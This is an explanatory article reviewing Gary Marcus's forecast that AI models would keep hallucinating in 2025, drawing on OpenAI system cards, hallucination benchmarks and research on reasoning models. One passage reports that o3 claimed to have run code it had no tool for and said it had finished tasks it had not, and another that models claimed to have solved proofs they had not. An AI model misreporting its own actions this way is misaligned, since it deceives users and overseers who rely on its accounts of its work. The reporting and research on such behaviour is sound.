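# Gary Marcus's forecast that AI models would go on hallucinating in 2025, and how it turned out

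## What did Marcus predict, and why?

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, and a prominent critic of technology companies' claims about AI. Since 1998 he has argued that neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, perform poorly on cases unlike those they were trained on.

Around New Year 2025, Marcus published 25 predictions about AI in his newsletter. In three of them he said that AI systems would remain unreliable, stating falsehoods and making mistakes in reasoning. This was an unfashionable view at the time. Less than two weeks earlier OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had presented its o3 model, which OpenAI's president described as a breakthrough. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 most confident predictions as correct.

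### Language models, hallucinations and o3

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, it produces a likely next word or piece of a word, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This basic procedure includes no step that checks the answer against the facts, so a model can state a wrong date in the same confident tone as a correct one. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Marcus prefers "confabulation", the clinical word for what some patients with memory disorders do when they fill a gap with invented details and believe them.

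A reasoning model is a language model trained further, by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a scoring procedure rewards the successful attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said in remarks collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3, Oh My* that o1 was "just" a language model trained in this way and that o3 was the product of more such training.

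OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024, in a live stream that began at 10 a.m. San Francisco time (Willison, 2024, *Live blog*) and closed twelve days of product announcements. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of the "next phase" of AI (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*). The public could not yet use the model and saw only its scores, which were startling. On FrontierMath, a private collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, o3 reached 25%, while the best earlier result was 2%. It scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, where o1 had scored 78%, and 71.7% on SWE-bench, which tests software engineering. Mowshowitz also reported its estimated rating in programming contests, about 2,700, well above the 2,469 of the median gold medallist at the international olympiad for school pupils.

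The most debated result came from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. The solver sees a few pairs of grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that o3 scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times the computation. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year.

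None of these scores measures how often o3 makes something up when a person asks it an ordinary factual question.

### The list and its wording

Marcus's post, *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, dates from 31 December 2024 or 1 January 2025. In it he wishes his readers a happy new year, calls 2025 "this year" and mentions "yesterday's bet" with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They signed the bet on 30 December, so the later date is right only if "yesterday" meant the day the bet appeared.

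Marcus made 17 of the predictions with high confidence, 6 with medium and 2 with low. He was highly confident that there would be no artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever a human mind can do. He also had high confidence that profits from AI models would stay modest or nonexistent, driverless cars would stay confined to a modest number of cities, and copyright lawsuits would drag on. The three high-confidence predictions relevant here were that lack of reliability, hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" each "will continue to haunt generative AI", meaning systems that produce text, images or video.

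He gave no error rate, benchmark or threshold for any of the three. A developer could halve its model's hallucinations in 2025 and the prediction would still hold, as long as the remaining ones caused trouble. He did give numbers for some other predictions on the list, for example that AI would replace less than 10% of the work force and that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in the bet with Brundage by the end of 2025.

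Those tasks are the closest he came to a measurable claim about hallucination. One is to write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious hallucinations, and another is to write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases. Under Marcus and Brundage's bet, described in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if AI systems could perform eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage would give $20,000 if they could not.

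Marcus's three "haunt" predictions do not mention o1 or o3, and they would have come true even if every reasoning model had stopped hallucinating, as long as older chatbots still did. The connection to reasoning models has to come from other things Marcus wrote at the time.

One is the seventeenth item on the high-confidence list, where he stands by three predictions about o3 that he had made an hour before the demonstration. He published those three as an image, and his commentary in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, posted the day after the event, gives their drift. People would be amazed. They would be watching a curated demonstration and would not get to try the product. And o3 would work for some kinds of problem, such as mathematics and coding, without being reliable in open-ended domains. In April 2025 he recalled the forecast in similar terms. Marcus, in *OpenAI's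 o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, said he had predicted an AI that works some of the time but not always, and much better on some problems than on others. (He dated the prediction to November, a month before the demonstration, which looks like a slip.)

Marcus also predicted, with low confidence, that there might be no "GPT-5 level" model in 2025, meaning one that the AI community would recognise as a huge leap in every area. Instead, he wrote, there might be models like o1, good at tasks for which developers can create high-quality synthetic data and "only incrementally better than GPT-4" in other domains. He made a very similar claim about reasoning models among his most confident predictions. The low confidence here probably applied to whether anyone would release a GPT-5 level model, but he did not say so.

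### The argument

Marcus gave no reasons for the three items, but in the same post he said that weaknesses he had been pointing out since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* persisted, including those in factuality and reasoning. He added that AI would presumably solve all of these someday, but that current techniques had not been adequate. This is more modest than the position others often attribute to him. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, for example, associated him with the view that language models are a Silicon Valley folly and that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive any time soon, if ever.

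Marcus's reasoning starts from an experiment he published in 1998, which *Extrapolation in NLP* (Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) describes. A small neural network receives a whole number from 0 to 31 as five binary digits and has to return the same digits. It is trained only on even numbers, which all end in 0 in binary, and then tested on odd numbers, which all end in 1.

People find this trivial. They see that the rule is "copy the input" and apply it to the last digit like any other. The standard network of the time, a multilayer perceptron, does not. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, illustrates the difference with four-digit numbers:

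| Input | Typical human answer | Typical network answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0110 (even) | 0110 | 0110 |
| 0011 (odd) | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1001 (odd) | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 (odd) | 1111 | 1110 |

The network fails because training changes a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit that feeds it. The unit for the last input digit stays at zero throughout training, so its connections never change, and the last output unit learns to output zero every time. The network fits its examples perfectly without learning to copy. It generalises within its training distribution, the range of cases that resemble its examples, but fails on an out-of-distribution problem, one that differs in kind from them.

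Other researchers found a similar result with a different task. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) describes networks that were trained to reproduce numbers between −5 and 5, then tested on numbers between −20 and 20. Their errors rose steeply on both sides of the training range.

Mitchell and colleagues showed that the even-odd task is "surprisingly easy" to solve with a different design. A plain single-layer network failed, with a test error of 0.99, while four modified versions brought the error below 0.0001. One of the four applies a single learned operation at every digit position, so whatever it learns about the first digit carries over to the last. The 1998 result therefore doesn't show that neural networks in general are unable to generalize from even numbers to odd ones. But the designers had to build in the assumption that all positions work alike, and Mitchell and colleagues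 themselves thought the underlying difficulty was endemic in machine learning. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that no method extrapolates, and that what looks like extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes the old and new cases look the same. If he is right, a large model's ability to handle new cases depends on how many of them its internal representation makes look like old ones, which can't be determined from a network with five inputs.

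Marcus thought language models had inherited the weakness. In the 2020 paper he tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by having it continue short passages. When a passage said that clothes had been left at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected, GPT-2 placed them at "my mom's house". When six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, it gave the total as seventeen. Each time the model produced the right kind of word, a place or a number, but the wrong answer. The argument about distributions therefore also explains hallucination, because a system that has learned what kind of word fits a sentence, without keeping track of the facts, will produce plausible falsehoods. Marcus called such ability "pointillistic", because it works in many cases and fails unpredictably in others that look much the same.

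GPT-2 was long obsolete by the end of 2024, but Marcus had newer evidence. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, he had highlighted a study by six Apple researchers, one of whom said that just changing the names in a problem could alter results by about 10%.

Reasoning models posed a difficulty for Marcus's view, since they were improving fast at what he said neural networks did badly. He answered that the new training works where developers can generate endless practice problems in advance, as they can in mathematics and programming, where the problems are somewhat predictable. On this account, the models improved because developers expanded the training distribution to cover the test, not because the models learned to work outside it, so the gains need not carry over to open-ended tasks. Marcus wrote that OpenAI's demonstration dealt almost entirely with mathematics, coding and one style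 of IQ-like puzzle, and that he saw "zero evidence" that o3 could work reliably in open-ended domains.

Part of this was guesswork. OpenAI had not disclosed what it trained o3 on, as Marcus complained, and McAleese described the advance as "general-domain reasoning". Yet Mowshowitz, who was far more impressed by o3 and mocked Marcus's reaction to it, expected a similar unevenness. He thought models of this type should be relatively good at mathematics and code because step-by-step working helps most there and because a computer can most easily check the answers. That second reason is arguably better than the one Marcus gave, because reinforcement learning requires a way to decide which answers to reward. Tests can show whether a program works, but no comparable check exists for a biography of an obscure person.

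ARC-AGI was awkward for Marcus because Chollet had read o3's result as showing an ability to adapt to novel tasks that no GPT model had shown before. Marcus replied that o3 had already seen similar puzzles. OpenAI had included 75% of the public training puzzles, some two or three hundred examples, in the model's training. In *o3 "ARC AGI" postmortem megathread*, Marcus objected that no human needs so many examples, that nobody had tested a version of o3 without them, and that the puzzles do not test factuality at all. An OpenAI researcher answered that the examples were a tiny fraction of the training data and that the team had done no further tuning for the test. The scored puzzles were also different from the training puzzles. Marcus was right that a test of o3 without the examples was missing. Still, a few hundred examples are far fewer than the massive supply of synthetic problems that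 his explanation required, and o3's results on FrontierMath's private problems are hard to attribute to practice.

He could reply that they are still mathematics. But that reply exposes a weakness in his argument, because he never said in advance where the training distribution of a model like o3 ends, so any success can be counted as inside it and any failure as outside. His conclusion about the demonstration did not depend on that boundary, only on the fact that OpenAI had shown no open-ended tasks. He went further in predicting that o3 would prove unreliable on such tasks, and nobody outside OpenAI could test that broadly until the company released the model on 16 April 2025.

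## Did reasoning models still state falsehoods?

Reasoning models still stated falsehoods, and on OpenAI's own tests o3 stated more of them than o1 had. GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months after o3, made far fewer factual errors on ordinary questions. The best models had improved again by late 2026, but all of them still stated some falsehoods.

### What OpenAI found when it released o3

When OpenAI releases a model, it publishes a system card, a document describing the model's safety and reliability tests. In the card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) gave each model's accuracy and hallucination rate on two sets of factual questions. PersonQA covers publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA has about four thousand questions with short answers. The last two columns below are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

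| Test | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Questions answered | Errors per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 63% | 25% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 92% | 36% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 84% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 91% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 100% | 51% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 99% | 80% |

The calculations rely on the inference that both of OpenAI's figures are shares of all the questions, and that the remainder is abstention, meaning replies that give no specific answer. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's description of the tests as measuring accuracy on "attempted answers". But if the figures covered only attempted answers, they should add up to 100% for every model, and o1's PersonQA figures add up to 63%. In OpenAI's later blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), correct answers,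 errors and abstentions on SimpleQA do add up to 100%.

OpenAI explained the PersonQA result by saying that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more correct ones and more false ones. That is true, but it accounts for less than half of the rise in the hallucination rate. If o3 had answered 92% of the questions with o1's 25% error rate, its hallucination rate would have been about 23%, not 33%.

The remainder may still not mean that o3 was less reliable on any given question. It answered an extra 29% of the questions compared with o1, with correct answers rising by 12 percentage points and false ones by 17. If o1 had been declining the questions it was likely to get wrong, a model with the same knowledge that declined less often would produce similar figures. OpenAI wrote that more research was needed.

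o3 also made false statements about itself. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version and found that it often claimed to have taken actions, such as running code, that it had not taken and had no tool for. OpenAI later acknowledged the problem in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), adding that o3 sometimes reported finishing tasks it had not finished. In one test OpenAI took a set of questions about images and removed the images. It classed 87% of o3's replies as deceptive, against 9% for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5. When OpenAI deliberately broke the models' browsing tools, the figures were 61% and 11%.

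### Does training a model to reason make it less truthful?

Researchers can study this better by comparing an openly available reasoning model with the non-reasoning model it was built from. They cannot answer it by comparing o1 with o3, because both are reasoning models.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made a dozen such comparisons, using SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA. The results depended on how the models were trained. The four models that developers trained first on written examples of long reasoning and then with reinforcement learning all became more accurate. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Most models trained with only reinforcement learning got worse, and MiMo-7B fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Five models trained only to imitate the written reasoning of stronger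 models also got worse, by 0.4 to 9.6 points on the average of the two tests.

These figures count only correct answers, so a false answer and an "I don't know" score the same. By this measure o3 improved on o1, with higher accuracy on both of OpenAI's tests. DeepSeek-R1 and the others could therefore have made their gains while stating either more falsehoods or fewer.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports a more direct test on three benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, where the hallucination rate is the share of untruthful answers. Models trained with reinforcement learning or on long chains of reasoning had much higher rates on all three. The researchers examined 200 errors by hand and traced most to incorrect steps in the reasoning. They suspected that the cause was training that rewards a correct final answer regardless of how the model reached it.

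Researchers had not settled this question by January 2026. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of the research, reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but disagreement among researchers about those that have been through the full training recipe. It also cites work showing that letting a model think for longer does not reliably make it more accurate on facts.

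### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and said that one of its aims in training had been to reduce factual hallucinations. It first tested the new models with web search on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Another language model, also with web access, checked the replies for errors. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in OpenAI's system card, shows that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's factual claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% of o3's. The share of replies with at least one major error was 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking and 22.0% for o3. The new model made 7.2 correct claims per reply and o3 made 7.7, so the improvement did not come from saying much less.

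OpenAI also used two public collections of prompts that call for long answers. LongFact asks about concepts and about particular objects, such as people or places, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. The percentages below are shares of factual claims and come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

| Model and setting | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore, biographies |
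|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, with search | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o3, with search | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking, no search | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| o3, no search | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o, no search | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |

Almost a quarter of the claims in biographies that o3 wrote without search were false. GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, did far better. This is perhaps the clearest sign that o3 was a step backwards in factual accuracy. But gpt-5-thinking, also a reasoning model, made fewer errors in biographies than either of them, so reasoning training does not inevitably make a model less accurate.

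OpenAI ran all these tests on its own models, and the grading was imperfect. In the ChatGPT test, human checkers agreed with the automatic grader on only 75% of claims, although OpenAI found that the grader tended to be right when they disagreed. For the public prompts, the fact-checker was o3 itself. A threefold or fivefold drop is probably too large to be explained by grading errors, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

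The improvement was also much smaller on hard questions with short answers. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking gave a false answer to 40% of all questions, and o3, which OpenAI tested again, to 46%. The smaller models differed far more, as OpenAI showed in its September blog post:

| SimpleQA, share of all questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
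| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The newer model answered slightly fewer questions correctly than the older one, but it gave about a third as many false answers because it declined to answer more than half of the questions. When it did answer, it was still wrong more often than right.

### Why models guess

The blog post accompanied *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. The paper argued that models guess because training and testing reward guessing. The researchers developed the argument in a version published in *Nature* in April 2026.

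The first part concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) notes that any model that can generate statements can also classify them, by treating a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The paper proves that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which this classifier would misjudge statements. A model can learn to classify spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but it has no pattern from which to work out a birthday it hasn't seen.

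For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the hallucination rate is at least about as high as the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The number of facts seen once is a good guide to how many the model never saw, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. This holds even if the training data contain no errors. But it applies to a model straight after pretraining whose probabilities match the frequencies in its data, and later training can change the model's behaviour.

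The second part explains why later training has not solved the problem. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that guesses a birthday therefore has a 1-in-365 chance of a point it could not get by abstaining. Developers choose models and methods by these scores, so they favour models that guess.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1 point, answering therefore scores better on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3 points, when it is above 75%.

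They illustrated the problem by testing four leading models with a safeguard in which the model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges its two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5 this reduced accuracy from 49% to 42%, so the safeguard looks harmful on an ordinary leaderboard. But the score with a 1-point penalty for each false answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which implies that false answers fell from about 44% of all questions to about 14%.

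On this account, a model can always avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. OpenAI drew that conclusion in its blog post, and added that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions can't be answered. A model that declines more often gives fewer answers, and some of those it leaves out would have been correct.

It also requires a model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and the same experiment gives reason to doubt that models can. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to decline every question. The experiment also did not retrain any model under the new scoring, so it does not show how much changing the incentives would help. Marcus had blamed the techniques, while Kalai and colleagues blame the incentives. Neither changed enough in 2025 to give much reason to expect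 hallucination to disappear that year.

### The record to late 2026

The best evidence on the models available at the end of 2025 comes from *HALLUHARD*, a benchmark published in February 2026 by Fan, Delsad and colleagues. It has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a language model generated two follow-up questions in each conversation. Models had to cite sources for their factual claims. An automatic judge fetched the cited sources, including full PDFs, and checked a sample of claims against them. In the three non-programming fields, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims whose source is wrong or does not support them. In programming, it is the share of replies that contain an invented package, function or similar item.

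Averaged over the four fields, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with reasoning on, had rates of 53.8% and 38.2%. Search mostly eliminated citations of wrong or nonexistent sources. On research questions with search on, only 7.0% of Opus's claims had this error, but 29.5% attributed something to a source that did not support it.

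These rates are far above those in OpenAI's GPT-5 tests, partly because Fan and colleagues deliberately chose obscure material. They also used a stricter standard, counting a true statement as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it, so the rates overstate how many statements were false. The judge is also fallible. Its decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched those of human annotators 87.9% of the time.

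Fan and colleagues also ran some models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning reduced the hallucination rate from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5, but the rate for DeepSeek's model rose from 75.8% to 76.8%. More reasoning did not always lower the rate further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. In a separate test with short questions, models often declined to answer when asked about artworks or papers that did not exist, but tended to guess about real ones that were obscure.

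The testing company Artificial Analysis has tracked models over a longer period with its AA-Omniscience benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in November 2025. The main score runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, with no penalty for abstaining. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page.

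Artificial Analysis calculates the benchmark's hallucination rate by dividing wrong answers by all the questions the model did not answer correctly, whereas OpenAI's PersonQA rate apparently divides them by all questions. o3 failed to answer 41% of PersonQA questions correctly, including 33% to which it gave false answers, so its rate would be 80% by Artificial Analysis's method. A model can also get a low rate by that method if it often doesn't answer, whatever the reason. In September the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that ranks far from the top for accuracy.

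In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, which covers the harder version, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a score of 46. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 gave false answers to about 22% of all questions. Carbon gave false answers to about 5%, but got only about 59% right. Abstention can therefore remove most false answers from a leading model, as Kalai and colleagues argued, but the model with the highest accuracy still guessed on most of the questions it could not answer correctly.

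Most of what people ask a chatbot is easier than this. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put everyday civic questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026, and its staff assessed the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the results as mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated rules or figures as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied throughout. Answers to the same question also sometimes changed over time. A chatbot can make these mistakes without inventing anything, but they still mislead people who rely on it to learn what they are entitled to.

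## Did they still fail on unfamiliar problems?

For most of 2025, reasoning models still did badly on several tests that researchers had designed to be unfamiliar. The main exceptions were two gold-medal scores in mathematics in July, from systems the public could not yet use. By late 2026 newer models had overcome the most striking of these failures and had proved famous open theorems, but they still occasionally got questions wrong that most people find easy.

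### Testing a model whose training data are secret

Marcus's argument requires a problem to differ in kind from a model's training data. Researchers can't tell whether it does without knowing what the data contain, and companies such as OpenAI do not publish theirs. The model's answers alone don't settle the question, because a model may fail a familiar problem that is hard, or solve one that seems new because its training data included a similar one.

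Researchers have several ways around this, none of them perfect. They can use newly written problems, so that a model can't recall the answers, though it may have trained on thousands of similar problems. They can take a puzzle that comes in any size and enlarge it until the model fails. Or they can train a small model from scratch on data they made themselves, which lets them know exactly what is new to it, but such a model is very unlike the ones people use.

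In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University trained their own models, using strings of letters and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model had to write out the intermediate steps before its answer.

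The models solved every problem whose chain of operations they had been trained on. After training on three of the four possible chains, they got 0.01% of answers right on the fourth, although they wrote the correct steps every time. They got none right when a problem used an operation they had never seen. Other models had learned the two operations in one order and had to apply them in the other. They wrote the wrong steps but gave the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result. It seems unlikely that these models were working out their answers from the steps they wrote.

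This is the cleanest evidence for Marcus from 2025, and it has the same limitation as his 1998 experiment. A model that has seen only a few letter operations has had little chance to learn that operations can be combined freely. But Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they trained two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the letter puzzles. They also found that the failure was easy to repair. A model quickly learned the unseen chains when they made up only about 0.015% of the data in further training. Developers who hear of a failure may often be able to remove it just as easily, without making the model any better at the next unfamiliar problem.

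### The Tower of Hanoi

The most widely discussed test of the year came from Apple in June. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of discs sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five discs and 255 for eight.

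The models received the rules and a solved example with three discs, and had to list every move. A simulator checked the list, and a single illegal move failed the attempt. Each model made 25 attempts at each size. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five discs, succeeded less than 80% of the time with seven and almost never succeeded with eight. On every puzzle, the success rates of all the reasoning models fell to near zero beyond some size. As the models approached that size, they began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, did not help.

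In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating" and said it supported his distribution argument. But the Tower of Hanoi is an odd example of an unfamiliar problem. As he pointed out, code that solves it is all over the web, and a taller tower is the same puzzle with a longer answer. River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, fits his argument better. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too. Models failed with only three pairs, a version that takes 11 moves to solve, and could go wrong as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that larger versions of this puzzle are scarce on the web, though they could not check what the models had been trained on.

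The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment that Alex Lawsen wrote largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus. He argued first that the models were reaching the limit on answer length, or stopping early to avoid it. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for a solution with 12 discs but not 13.

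The token limit cannot explain the failures on the eight-disc puzzle, which needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit, and Marcus made the same point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues added that the first wrong move with eight discs typically came at around move 40. A small, constant risk of error on each move doesn't explain the results either. If that risk were high enough to produce an error by about move 40, the models should also have failed roughly half of the five-disc puzzles.

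Lawsen was also right that Apple's paper counted unsolvable puzzles as failures. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, as it did in Apple's paper. Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable cases and replied that the models were already failing with three pairs. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed Lawsen's comment as an "error-ridden joke". It had begun as a joke, and Lawsen had to correct several mistakes in it, but this objection was sound.

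Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran only a few trials. Marcus took this as a vindication, because code is symbolic and he had long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic methods. He also compared the models to a student who uses software in a calculus exam meant to test understanding. The comparison is a fair defence of Apple's test, but it doesn't support the distribution argument. A correct program works for any number of discs, so a model that writes one has the general rule, even if it learned the program from the web. The models could not carry out a long procedure by hand without a mistake, which makes them unreliable but has little to do with unfamiliarity.

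Marcus conceded that many people also fail with eight discs, but said machines ought to do better than people. Lawrence Chan, who reproduced some of Apple's results for *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, objected to inferring a fundamental limit on what language models can do from failures on four toy puzzles.

### New problems in mathematics

In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave reasoning models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025). The problems require full proofs, while many earlier tests had asked only for a final number. Each model tried each problem four times, and two experts graded every solution. The six models in the first round, including o1-pro and o3-mini, averaged between 0.9 and 2.0 points out of 42. In later rounds o3 scored 9.1 and an updated DeepSeek-R1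 scored 12.6, but both came out after the problems were public, so they may have seen solutions in training.

The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Davis and Marcus (2025), in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, thought this mattered more than the low scores, since many professional mathematicians would struggle with these problems too. A person usually knows when a proof has failed. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 said it could not give a rigorous solution.

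Four months later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, an even harder competition. Both scored 35 out of 42, exactly the cutoff for a gold medal. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's system worked in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit and that the competition's coordinators graded its proofs. OpenAI did not enter the competition. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), it ran its model on the problems itself and hired its own judges.

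Publicly available models were far behind. Davis and Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, cited a test on the same problems in which Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13 points and no other public model averaged more than 7, all too low even for bronze. Davis and Marcus also mentioned two researchers who got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of the six problems by leading it through a multi-step procedure, with problem-specific hints for two problems. Part of the gap may therefore have come from how people ran the models.

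Davis and Marcus called the gold scores "awfully impressive" but saw little reason to assume that the undisclosed methods behind them would work on other kinds of problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had forecast that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year, and they dismissed this as "pure fantasy".

Whether the gold medals count against Marcus depends on how much a problem has to differ from the training data to be out of distribution. The problems were new, so the systems could not have recalled the answers. But the competition dates from 1959 and draws on the same few areas of mathematics, and Google DeepMind had given its system a collection of good solutions and general hints on olympiad problems. If out-of-distribution problems have to differ in kind from the training data, new olympiad problems probably don't qualify.

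But the same is true of the American problems in March, and Marcus had used those results as evidence because the problems were new and hard to prepare for. If he counts the failures in March, he also has to count the successes in July. Leaving out both would remove some of his best evidence from 2025, although the false claims of success would still support his prediction that models would be unreliable.

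### Puzzles designed to be new

Chollet's ARC puzzles are a better test of how models handle unfamiliar problems, because their designers try to make each one unique. In the second version, ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle may combine several rules or make a rule depend on its context. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that the released o3, at its medium setting, solved 53% of the original puzzles and 3% of the new ones. They treat anything under 5% as noise. Each new puzzle had been solved by at least two ordinary people, and people succeeded in about 75% of their attempts.

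Even the 53% was well below both of o3's scores in the December demonstration. In *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, Marcus saw this as a reason to distrust OpenAI's demonstrations. The comparison is incomplete because o3 kept timing out at its high setting, so the testers could not finish a run.

The fall from 53% to 3% looks like what Marcus had predicted, but it does not measure unfamiliarity alone, because the new puzzles are also harder. The format was the same, and o3 had trained on puzzles of this type, but it could not handle new combinations of rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) estimates that the new puzzles take people about ten times as long as the old ones.

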